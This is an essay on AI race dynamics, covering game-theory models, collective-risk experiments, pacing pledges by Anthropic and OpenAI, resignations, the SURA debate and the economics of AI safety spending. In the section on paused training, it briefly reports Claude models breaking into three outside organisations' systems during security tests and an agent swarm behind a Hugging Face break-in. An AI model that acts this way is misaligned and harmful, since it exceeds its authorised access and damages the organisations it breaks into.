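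These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions about real companies. The model has a single winner, and each team chooses its safety level only once. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that winner-take-all assumptions may be wrong if several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if spying and independent discovery prevent a monopoly. A company that expected to share the market would have less reason to cut corners on safety.

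Real companies can also watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI. In the model, safety research advances steadily but more slowly than AI development at full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits.

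Whether companies race depends on how high the risk is compared with the profit from going faster. Suppose that, at full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 10%. Suppose also that safety research advances at half of full speed, and that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the companies go beyond the safe level. If both companies race, their profits grow by about 10% a year, and if both keep pace with safety research, by about 5%. When the risk is below about 5% a year, racing is worth more to them than safety, and they can't sustain a slower pace. Above about 10% a year, constant racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival races on. Between these values, the companies may either race or keep to the slower pace, depending on what they expect of each other.

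Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less profit by waiting for it. Faster profit growth has the opposite effect and can make racing attractive even at a high risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company cares only about its own lost profit, so executives who also care about other people's lives should be more willing to slow down.

In this model, unlike Armstrong's, more information helps at intermediate levels of risk. With the numbers above, a company that develops an AI model secretly for six months before releasing it can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The longer it can hide its progress, the more it gains by racing. If rivals see the progress at once, they can race too, and that threat keeps everyone at the slower pace. Armstrong's teams cannot respond to each other, so they learn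 only how hard they have to compete. Outside evaluators might avoid the harm that information does in Armstrong's model by confirming that a company is keeping to the agreed pace without revealing exactly how far it has got.

### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

Experiments test whether people behave as these models assume. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with 180 students in 30 groups of six. Each student received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If a group's fund reached €120 by the end, its members kept the rest of their money. Otherwise they risked losing all of it. The probability of loss, which the students knew from the start, was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the last ten.

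To reach the target, students had to pay an average of €20 each, which left them with €20. If nobody paid, each would keep €40 with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is now the probability of loss. The two options are worth the same when 40(1 − *p*) = 20, so the break-even probability is 50%. At 90%, a group that pays nothing keeps an average of only €4 per person, so paying is far better. At 10%, it keeps an average of €36, so paying makes little sense. More generally, a group that cares only about its average winnings should pay if the probability of losing everything is greater than the share of its money it has to give up.

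None of the groups reached the target when the risk was 10%, and one did when it was 50%. At 90%, only five of the ten succeeded. The other five fell just short, although each of their members could expect to lose most of what they had left. Students who had paid their share may have waited for others to make up the difference, and anyone who expected the group to fail had reason to stop paying. A group can therefore fail because its members disagree about who should pay, even when they all know that the danger is great.

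Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied how people behave when they do not know how much they must contribute to prevent a loss. They had 400 students play in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, of which the first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. In other versions, a computerised wheel set the size of the loss (between €10 and €20), the number of chips needed (between 100 and 200), or both, after the students had contributed. Before contributing, students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

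| What the students knew | Average pledge, in chips | Average contribution, in chips | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold and the loss | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| The threshold only | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| The loss only | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

When students knew the threshold, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. Each student's share of 15 chips cost €6, and a student who expected the others to pay could prevent a loss of about €15 by paying too. The students were therefore in a trust game, and 98% of them contributed at least as much as they had pledged.

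Uncertainty about the threshold changed the incentives. Once a group had contributed 100 chips, each further chip lowered the probability of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip also earned each of them €0.05. A student who paid €1 for a chip got €0.20 back, although the group gained €2. This is Olson's problem again, and the students reacted much as he would have expected. They pledged slightly more than students who knew the threshold, but contributed about half as much. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% contributed less than they had pledged.

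### The unknown threshold in AI

Nobody knows where the threshold lies for AI, either. Researchers cannot say how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, or how many more rounds of training would produce such a system. A company that cancels one round bears the full loss itself, while everyone shares a small and uncertain reduction in the risk. Its position is much like that of a student deciding whether to pay €1 for another chip. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, can always see how much capability is safe.

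Barrett and Dannenberg's students also had more information than AI companies do. They knew that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips and that every number in this range was equally likely. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews experiments on whether knowing the odds helps. Some found that groups did better with this knowledge, while others found no significant difference.

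Researchers could try to locate the threshold for AI, but they would have to narrow it down quite precisely. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a selfish student would pay €1 for another chip only if the possible thresholds spanned fewer than about 16 chips, rather than the game's 100, because each chip would then lower the probability of the loss by more than six percentage points.

Companies or governments could also agree on a limit that everyone can observe, such as a cap on the computing power used for training. They would then know who had broken the agreement, even if the cap was too high or too low. But the cap would need penalties, because it is arbitrary and exceeding it slightly need not cause a disaster, so each would still be tempted to do so.

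Even a vague warning can do some good, because people cooperate more when they face an unknown threshold than when there is no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. The students who faced an uncertain threshold contributed nearly eight chips on average, although game theory predicted that they would give nothing. People are evidently less selfish than the theory assumes, but the students still gave too little to avert catastrophe in the game.

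A more recent experiment suggests that people in a race pay less attention to the risk than to their rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Unsafe development moved a player forward by 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a larger immediate payoff. But the more often players chose it, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum probability of this setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

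In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their preregistered hypotheses had failed, so other researchers need to confirm them. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. If the patterns carry over to AI companies, proof that rivals are being careful may do more to slow them down than further warnings about the danger.

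### Who goes first

People who copy each other's recklessness may also copy restraint if someone shows it first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), explains how such a process can spread or stall. It defines a person's threshold as the share of a group that must already have joined an action before that person joins too, which is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. This threshold is unrelated to the catastrophe threshold in the experiments.

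Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person will riot alone, a second needs to see one rioter, a third needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If we replace the person who needs to see one rioter with someone who needs to see two, the riot ends with a single broken window. The two crowds are almost identical, but an observer would probably describe the first as radical and the second as peaceful. Granovetter concludes that we should be careful about inferring what people want from what their group does. If few companies slow down, or few worried citizens join a protest, many of the others may still be willing to follow.

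Now imagine five AI companies. A and B would each slow down if at least one other company did, C if two others did, D if three did and E if all four did. None will go first, so none slows down, although all five would be content if everyone did. Then B publicly pledges to slow down as soon as one other company does. A now knows that B will follow, so it can safely go first. B follows A, and C, D and E then join in turn as their conditions are met. B's conditional pledge has started a cascade without B having to risk acting alone.

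Such pledges can also keep a cascade going where it would otherwise stop. If C needs three others instead of two, the cascade stops after A and B, because C and D are each waiting for a third company. If both pledge to slow down once three others do, each can count the other as the third, so they join together and E follows. Granovetter's crowd could not do this because its members only watched each other and did not announce their thresholds.

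Amodei's proposal that companies agree on common limits follows a similar logic, since no company would have to accept the limits alone. American states already use a conditional pledge in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Member states promise to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, but only once the members control a majority of electoral votes. Such a pledge is easy to make, but it has no effect if too few others join. Maryland was the first to join the compact, in 2007, and it has still not taken effect.

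If every company makes its pledge conditional on all its rivals taking part, a single company can block the agreement. A pledge that requires, say, four of the five largest developers is harder to block, but it leaves its signatories exposed to competition from the fifth. The pledges must also be credible. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment broke most of their pledges when they did not know the threshold, and a company would have at least as much reason to break its pledge if nobody could check on it.

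### Players who see no danger

Almost all the experimental evidence on such dilemmas comes from students. Barrett and Dannenberg list 20 comparable studies, and only one used other participants. The students in their own experiment were anonymous, played the real game once and could lose at most €20 if they missed the target. Company heads know each other, meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, all of which should make cooperation easier. They also answer to investors and compete for billions of dollars, which makes it harder. It is therefore hard to say whether they would cooperate more or less than the students did.

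The experiments also leave out disagreement about the danger, which may be the greatest obstacle. Experimenters told the students what would happen if they failed, and the students had no reason to doubt it. AI companies and governments disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible. Suppose one company believes in the danger and values racing alone at 3, as in the trust game, while a more sceptical rival values it at 5. The sceptic races whatever the other does. The first company knows this, so however well it understands the danger, it races too, because it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back.

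More research may not persuade sceptics. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that some disagreements persist however much information and time people have. They write mainly about moral values, but some disputes about AI persist too. In their view, societies hold together because courts, legislatures and customs let people live with their disagreements. People often obey laws they dislike because they accept the process that produced them, fear punishment or benefit from the system as a whole.

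A law could work in the same way for AI companies. If racing carried a penalty slightly above 1, the sceptic would hold back if it expected the other company to do so, even if it still thought the danger imaginary. But some sceptics see racing as ordinary competition that produces better products, and may value mutual racing at 4 and mutual restraint at only 2. Such a company would have no reason to want an agreement, however trustworthy its rivals were, and would have good reason to oppose the law.

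## Restraint by AI companies and their employees

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking governments for tools to slow AI development. They did not ask their own employers to stop. This was a reasonable choice for people in their position, because a law can slow every company at once, whereas if one company stops, its rivals carry on. A government can also acquire such tools before it decides to use them, so people who disagree about when to slow down can make the same request. The drawback is that the signatories keep building AI until governments act.

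Amodei linked to the letter in his September essay and used its name for his own plan. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than the one behind the break-in, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

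### What the companies held back

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under the new policy, Anthropic can continue when competition is closest, which is also when it has the strongest reason to cut corners, although a company that pauses alone while its rivals are level with it may achieve little.

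In April Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's conduct, adds that a group of outsiders gained access to the model on the first day.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after the summer's break-ins. OpenAI says that for two weeks in August it stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, on models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its Claude models gained access to three outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their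 willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

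Anthropic took further steps on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as the first towards voluntarily following the law that Amodei would like Congress to pass. Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay is at least six weeks, that no safety incident caused it, and that Anthropic will extend it if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January. The company also paused general release of new frontier models and postponed full internal use of one. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help improve future models, though it may use the model for safety work in the meantime.

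Anthropic says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Infocom reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is due to move more than 100 others.

The table lists each act of restraint next to what the same company did before or soon afterwards. Most of the launch dates come from Freedom Bunker.

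| 2026 | What the company held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: public release of Mythos Preview | General release of Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June |
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, for two weeks or slightly longer | Launch of GPT-6 Sol on 22 September |
| August | Anthropic: riskier training environments, for several weeks | Launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
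| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra among the leading models by November |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of the next model, and new general releases | Launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, stock market listing on 19 November |

In each case up to September, the company postponed or withheld something for weeks or months, then carried on with a similar or stronger model. Anthropic's November measures were still in force on 30 November, and the launches and the listing alongside them came before Amodei's essay. This is what Amodei promised, since he called for pacing, not a halt. But nobody has shown that any of these measures delayed frontier AI as a whole.

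### How much the restraint cost

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and between about an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months.

The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's own speed. At the doubled pace that METR estimated, a company could stop all work for six weeks, resume for six, and end up where twelve weeks at its old pace would have taken it. Anthropic did not stop all work, because it could continue to improve the models it had already pretrained.

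The 14-day wait is an even smaller sacrifice for Anthropic, because the new model's predecessor can continue the research in the meantime. Anthropic loses only two weeks of the new model's advantage over the old one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI considers even this too short, and Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

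The financial cost of this restraint is harder to assess. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly, and he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but outsiders cannot check what it would otherwise have earned. The delays did not seem to deter investors much. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market listing on record, after disclosing in its prospectus that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day and later fell to around $1.3 trillion. The shares dipped below their issue price of $83 in the following week, but were at $98.85 on the morning of 30 November. AI companies' share prices were generally falling at the time, so these movements are weak evidence of what the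 delays cost Anthropic.

Competitors kept releasing new models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A Google manager had already spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

Some critics think Anthropic simply missed its schedule and presented the delay as a sacrifice. The prospectus makes this less likely, because it mentioned the delay a month before the essay, and a company can be sued for misleading investors. It described the delay as a way to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, from theft. The weights are also Anthropic's most valuable property, so protecting them served both safety and the company's own interests.

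Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could help establish why a company delayed a model. In September Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes both commitments but finds that neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative about the company's speed.

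### Can one company's example restrain the others?

Amodei wants Anthropic's restraint to spread to other AI companies, in what he calls a "Race to the Top", since he doesn't expect it to make AI safe by itself. Many people who accept a job at Anthropic tell him they chose it because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few refusals those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

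If he is right, people can influence a company by refusing to work for it. But the evidence is his own recollection, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices even if those practices didn't determine their choice. This pressure probably works best for practices that are easy to copy. OpenAI could match the promise on evaluators within days without losing customers, whereas matching a six-week delay would mean falling six weeks behind Google.

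Amodei acknowledges that a company trying to lead by example has more influence when it is ahead, but that by staying ahead it speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad tradeoff, because he thinks even the practices at the "top" are woefully inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. This is at least candid, given that Anthropic withdrew its earlier pledge in February, but rivals have little reason to slow down because of measures that Anthropic can drop at any time.

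### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

Hours after Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI proposed a different kind of restraint. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argue that even an AI that shared human values perfectly could slip out of human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models do. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future.

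OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text word by word, so better models score lower on the same text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

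Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could use such techniques to make its model far more capable while staying within a perplexity limit. OpenAI also calculates its figures on internal code that outsiders can't examine. Even modest language models predict text better than people do, so a perplexity score doesn't show how far a model is ahead of people at anything else.

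The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Altman himself calls it a "high-level idea". For now, its practical result is OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores, although competitors could learn from them. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure of capability. However, he wants the law to set the limits, while OpenAI would leave them to an agreement between companies. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether its rivals were being equally careful, which are good reasons to have a common standard and even better reasons to enforce it.

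### Resignations and lost shares

Employees can hold back more decisively than their companies because they can leave. Some have given up a great deal of money to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a promise never to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth by refusing. Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, about ten weeks before the company's record listing and, according to NDTV, before his shares had vested.

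Kokotajlo's refusal had a clear effect on OpenAI's exit agreements, but the company did not slow its AI development. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former staff from them and let him keep his shares. Other former employees could then speak freely, which may have made later warnings easier. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, now one of the best-known sources of forecasts about AI.

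Amodei published his first essay days after Coxon's resignation. He gives two reasons for his change of mind, and neither is a resignation, but unease inside Anthropic may still have influenced when he published.

Departures can also make matters worse. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's long-term alignment team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike continued his work at Anthropic. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI, partly over safety concerns, and then built one of its strongest competitors. Employees who stay have some influence too, as the protests over Brockman's political donations showed.

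### Should people stop even if nobody else does?

David Sacks, a White House adviser who opposes a slowdown, has argued that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Many people who fear AI far more than Sacks does have reached a similar conclusion. The essayist Scott Alexander, who shares their fear, argued against them in a November 2026 post called "Against SURA" (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness").

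Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition. Under this definition, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects the others to keep racing. Its employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China continues.

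Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks a pause will probably not happen, so humanity should prepare for Plan C, his name for all the futures without one. In a good version of Plan C, the most careful companies would build dangerous AI well before anyone else, spend their lead making it safe, and release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. If careful people all leave the industry, they may make a pause slightly more likely, but those who remain will be worse at handling dangerous AI if there is no pause.

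A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this argument depends on one's view of alignment. Suppose that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and that humanity has a 95% chance of surviving with a pause and a 75% chance without one. Its overall chance of survival is then 77%. Each percentage point added to the chance of a pause raises this figure by 0.2 points, and each point taken off the chance of survival without a pause lowers it by 0.9 points. To break even, a wave of resignations would have to make a pause 4.5 points more likely for every point by which less safety work inside the companies reduced the chance of survival without a pause. If that chance were only 10% to begin with, about one point would be enough.

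Alexander is relatively optimistic. He told Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, that he puts the overall risk of doom at 25% and that a really good Plan C would have a better than 90% chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect that a company could solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. The plan looks even harder given Amodei's description of the industry, in which American companies seldom lead one another by that long.

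Mowshowitz agrees that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in futures without a pause, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees with Alexander that Plan C could succeed by having researchers combine imperfect methods until AI could take over the work of alignment. But he sees several ways the risk could exceed 90%. The methods might fail, the companies might apply them badly, or people might have no workable plan for living with superintelligence even if it were aligned.

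The two also disagree about the effects of resignations. Alexander thinks they harm Plan C and may not even help Plan A. Mowshowitz expects reasonable forms of stopping and speaking out to help both on balance, since public concern also puts pressure on companies that keep racing. If he is right, there is no trade-off between the plans, and the exchange rate in the calculation doesn't matter. The cases of Kokotajlo and Leike suggest that the effect depends on who resigns. A well-known capabilities researcher who leaves can slow a company slightly and attract attention, while an alignment researcher who leaves may never be replaced.

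Another disagreement is moral. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs an exceptionally good reason, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Alexander compares such work to using frontier AI, which also supports the companies a little. Mowshowitz replies that a customer's small contribution to revenue is nothing like developing the technology.

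Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, goes further in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), arguing that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to race. In both, a group decides that it is the good side and must therefore get to powerful AI first. The objection has force because a company in Beijing could use the same argument, and each side's preparations would then confirm the other's fears. But it does not show that stopping unilaterally would help, and Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his view.

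Alexander and Mowshowitz agree more than the titles of their posts suggest. Both want a global pause, and Mowshowitz denies that there is any consensus for stopping unilaterally in all cases. Amodei disagrees more with both, because he thinks a pause is undesirable as well as infeasible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

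### Do slower companies protect themselves from competition?

People who do not fear a catastrophe often suspect a commercial motive behind calls for restraint. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that leading companies can afford large legal teams and would end up writing rules that keep others out. Mark Zuckerberg told AI companies to police themselves without forming a cartel. A critic on social media accused Anthropic of asking the government to make its competitors wait until it had caught up.

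Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, not to start-ups that build products on existing models, which answers part of this charge. The proposed waiting period would even favour followers, because it restricts only a model much more capable than earlier ones. A company with a three-month lead could lose much of the benefit of its newest model during a wait of 60 to 90 days, while a rival catches up. The charge is stronger for companies trying to reach the frontier. They would have to pay for tests, security and evaluators that Anthropic already has, and a regulator could block their training before they had anything to sell.

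Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI makes nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic wants to reach recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible. He agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but bases his accusation on the company's lobbying. He says Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would override certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports stricter safeguards, is evidence against such a sweeping judgement, but the bill is hard to reconcile with the essay.

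Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that even a sincere version of the plan could protect the companies. They argue that nobody knows how to predict reliably how dangerous a model will become, so regulators who assess models one by one might officially approve a dangerous one.

Amodei has promised to make his five principles for legislation one of his top priorities as chief executive, but Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong laws anyway. He suggests that an easy way to settle this would be for someone to draft the strong federal bill that the essay describes and for Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

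## How much sacrifice the risk would justify and who would bear it

If a law slowed every frontier company, people outside those companies would lose something too. It could delay new medicines, shrink pension savings and leave data-centre builders without work. Whether these losses are worthwhile depends on how much the law would reduce the danger and how much people value being safer.

### The value of a small reduction in risk

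People often trade money against safety, as when they demand higher wages for dangerous jobs or pay extra for a safer car. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It is not the price of any particular person, and hardly anyone would accept certain death in exchange for it. US government agencies use about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

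The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than the United States' annual GDP per head of about $85,000. But the spending would protect the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so it makes sense to spread it out. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, spreading the $100,000 over that period comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. The calculation is selfish, since it gives no weight to future generations.

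By this reasoning, even sceptical forecasts can justify some sacrifice. In an older study, AI experts typically put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, put it at only 0.38%. Removing even the smaller risk would be worth up to $38,000 per person, or about $500 a year until 2100. The method stops making sense when the estimated risk is high. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would make safety worth over $1 million per person, which most people could never pay. The $10 million figure also comes from small risks to individuals, and people may feel differently about a danger that would also kill their children and everyone they know.

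Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The pandemic carried a mortality risk of around 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity. He thinks a similar effort against AI could be worthwhile, because many experts consider its risks at least as large. The comparison shows that a rich country can bear such a loss, but not that 4% was the right amount to give up. Jones notes that hardly anyone thinks it was, and that the pandemic was short. People were also reacting to deaths around them, whereas they would have nothing to react to before an AI catastrophe began.

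### How much to spend on safety

Valuing safety doesn't tell a government how much to spend, because the money may achieve little. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk, and the catastrophe either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of about ten years. At the best level of spending,

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *δ* is the risk and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Effectiveness, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With *η* at 0.01, *δ* at 1% and *v* at 180, the best share is about 1.8%.

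For his main results, Jones assumes that spending becomes less effective as it rises. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The table shows how the recommendation changes with these assumptions.

| Assumption | Recommended spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
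| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A full year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

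These percentages seem too high even if one accepts Jones's value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American at present incomes. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The most likely explanation is that the equations in the March 2025 version of the paper include the benefit of ten years of safety spending but only one year of the lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption are included, optimal spending in the baseline case drops to zero. It is then 15.8% only if the risk is 10% instead of 1%.

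A simpler test is to ask how much a given budget would have to reduce the risk. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 per American, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of the risk if the risk is 1%, and less than a hundredth of it if the risk is 10%. The case for the first few billion dollars is much stronger. A programme of $1 billion a year costs each American about $30 over a decade and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least three in a million.

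Nobody has measured what such programmes achieve. Safety research may still have cheap improvements to make, or it may be shorter of good ideas and capable people than of money. Companies could also use a cheap safety technique to justify moving faster. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

Current global spending is also hard to estimate, because companies don't report safety research as a separate expense and may count ordinary product testing as part of it. The pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist (2025) claims in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* that spending is more than a thousand times too low. Since 1% of US GDP is about $290 billion, this would put current spending below $290 million a year. The claim relies on Jones's recommendations and appears in a forum post written with the help of AI, so it is a weak basis for a budget.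 But even if spending were several times higher, it would still be far below 1% of GDP.

Growiec and Prettner reach an even more demanding conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that even if the risk is only about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year in return for certain safety and an economy that grows by 30% a year. They are estimating the most society should give up for a perfect solution, and no such solution is available.

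### The cost of delay

Safety spending need not delay AI's benefits, but a pause would. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year.

How much sacrifice the risk would justify depends on how much people gain from becoming richer when they are already rich. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, the prospect of great wealth can justify taking a large risk. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, even unlimited wealth has a limited value. A simplified calculation shows the difference. It assumes that the benefits arrive at once and that a year of life is worth about 4.5 times a person's annual consumption, a value taken from Jones's later paper.

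| What AI would bring | Largest acceptable risk if every doubling of income adds the same | Largest acceptable risk if each doubling adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the income | 34% | 17% |
| A hundred times the income | 51% | 18% |
| The same income but twice as many years to live | 50% | 50% |

Longer lives do not lose their value the way extra wealth does, because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones finds explosive growth worth the risk only if people keep benefiting from extra wealth roughly as in the first version of his model, or if AI greatly extends their lives. How much people would lose by delaying AI therefore depends largely on what it could do for medicine.

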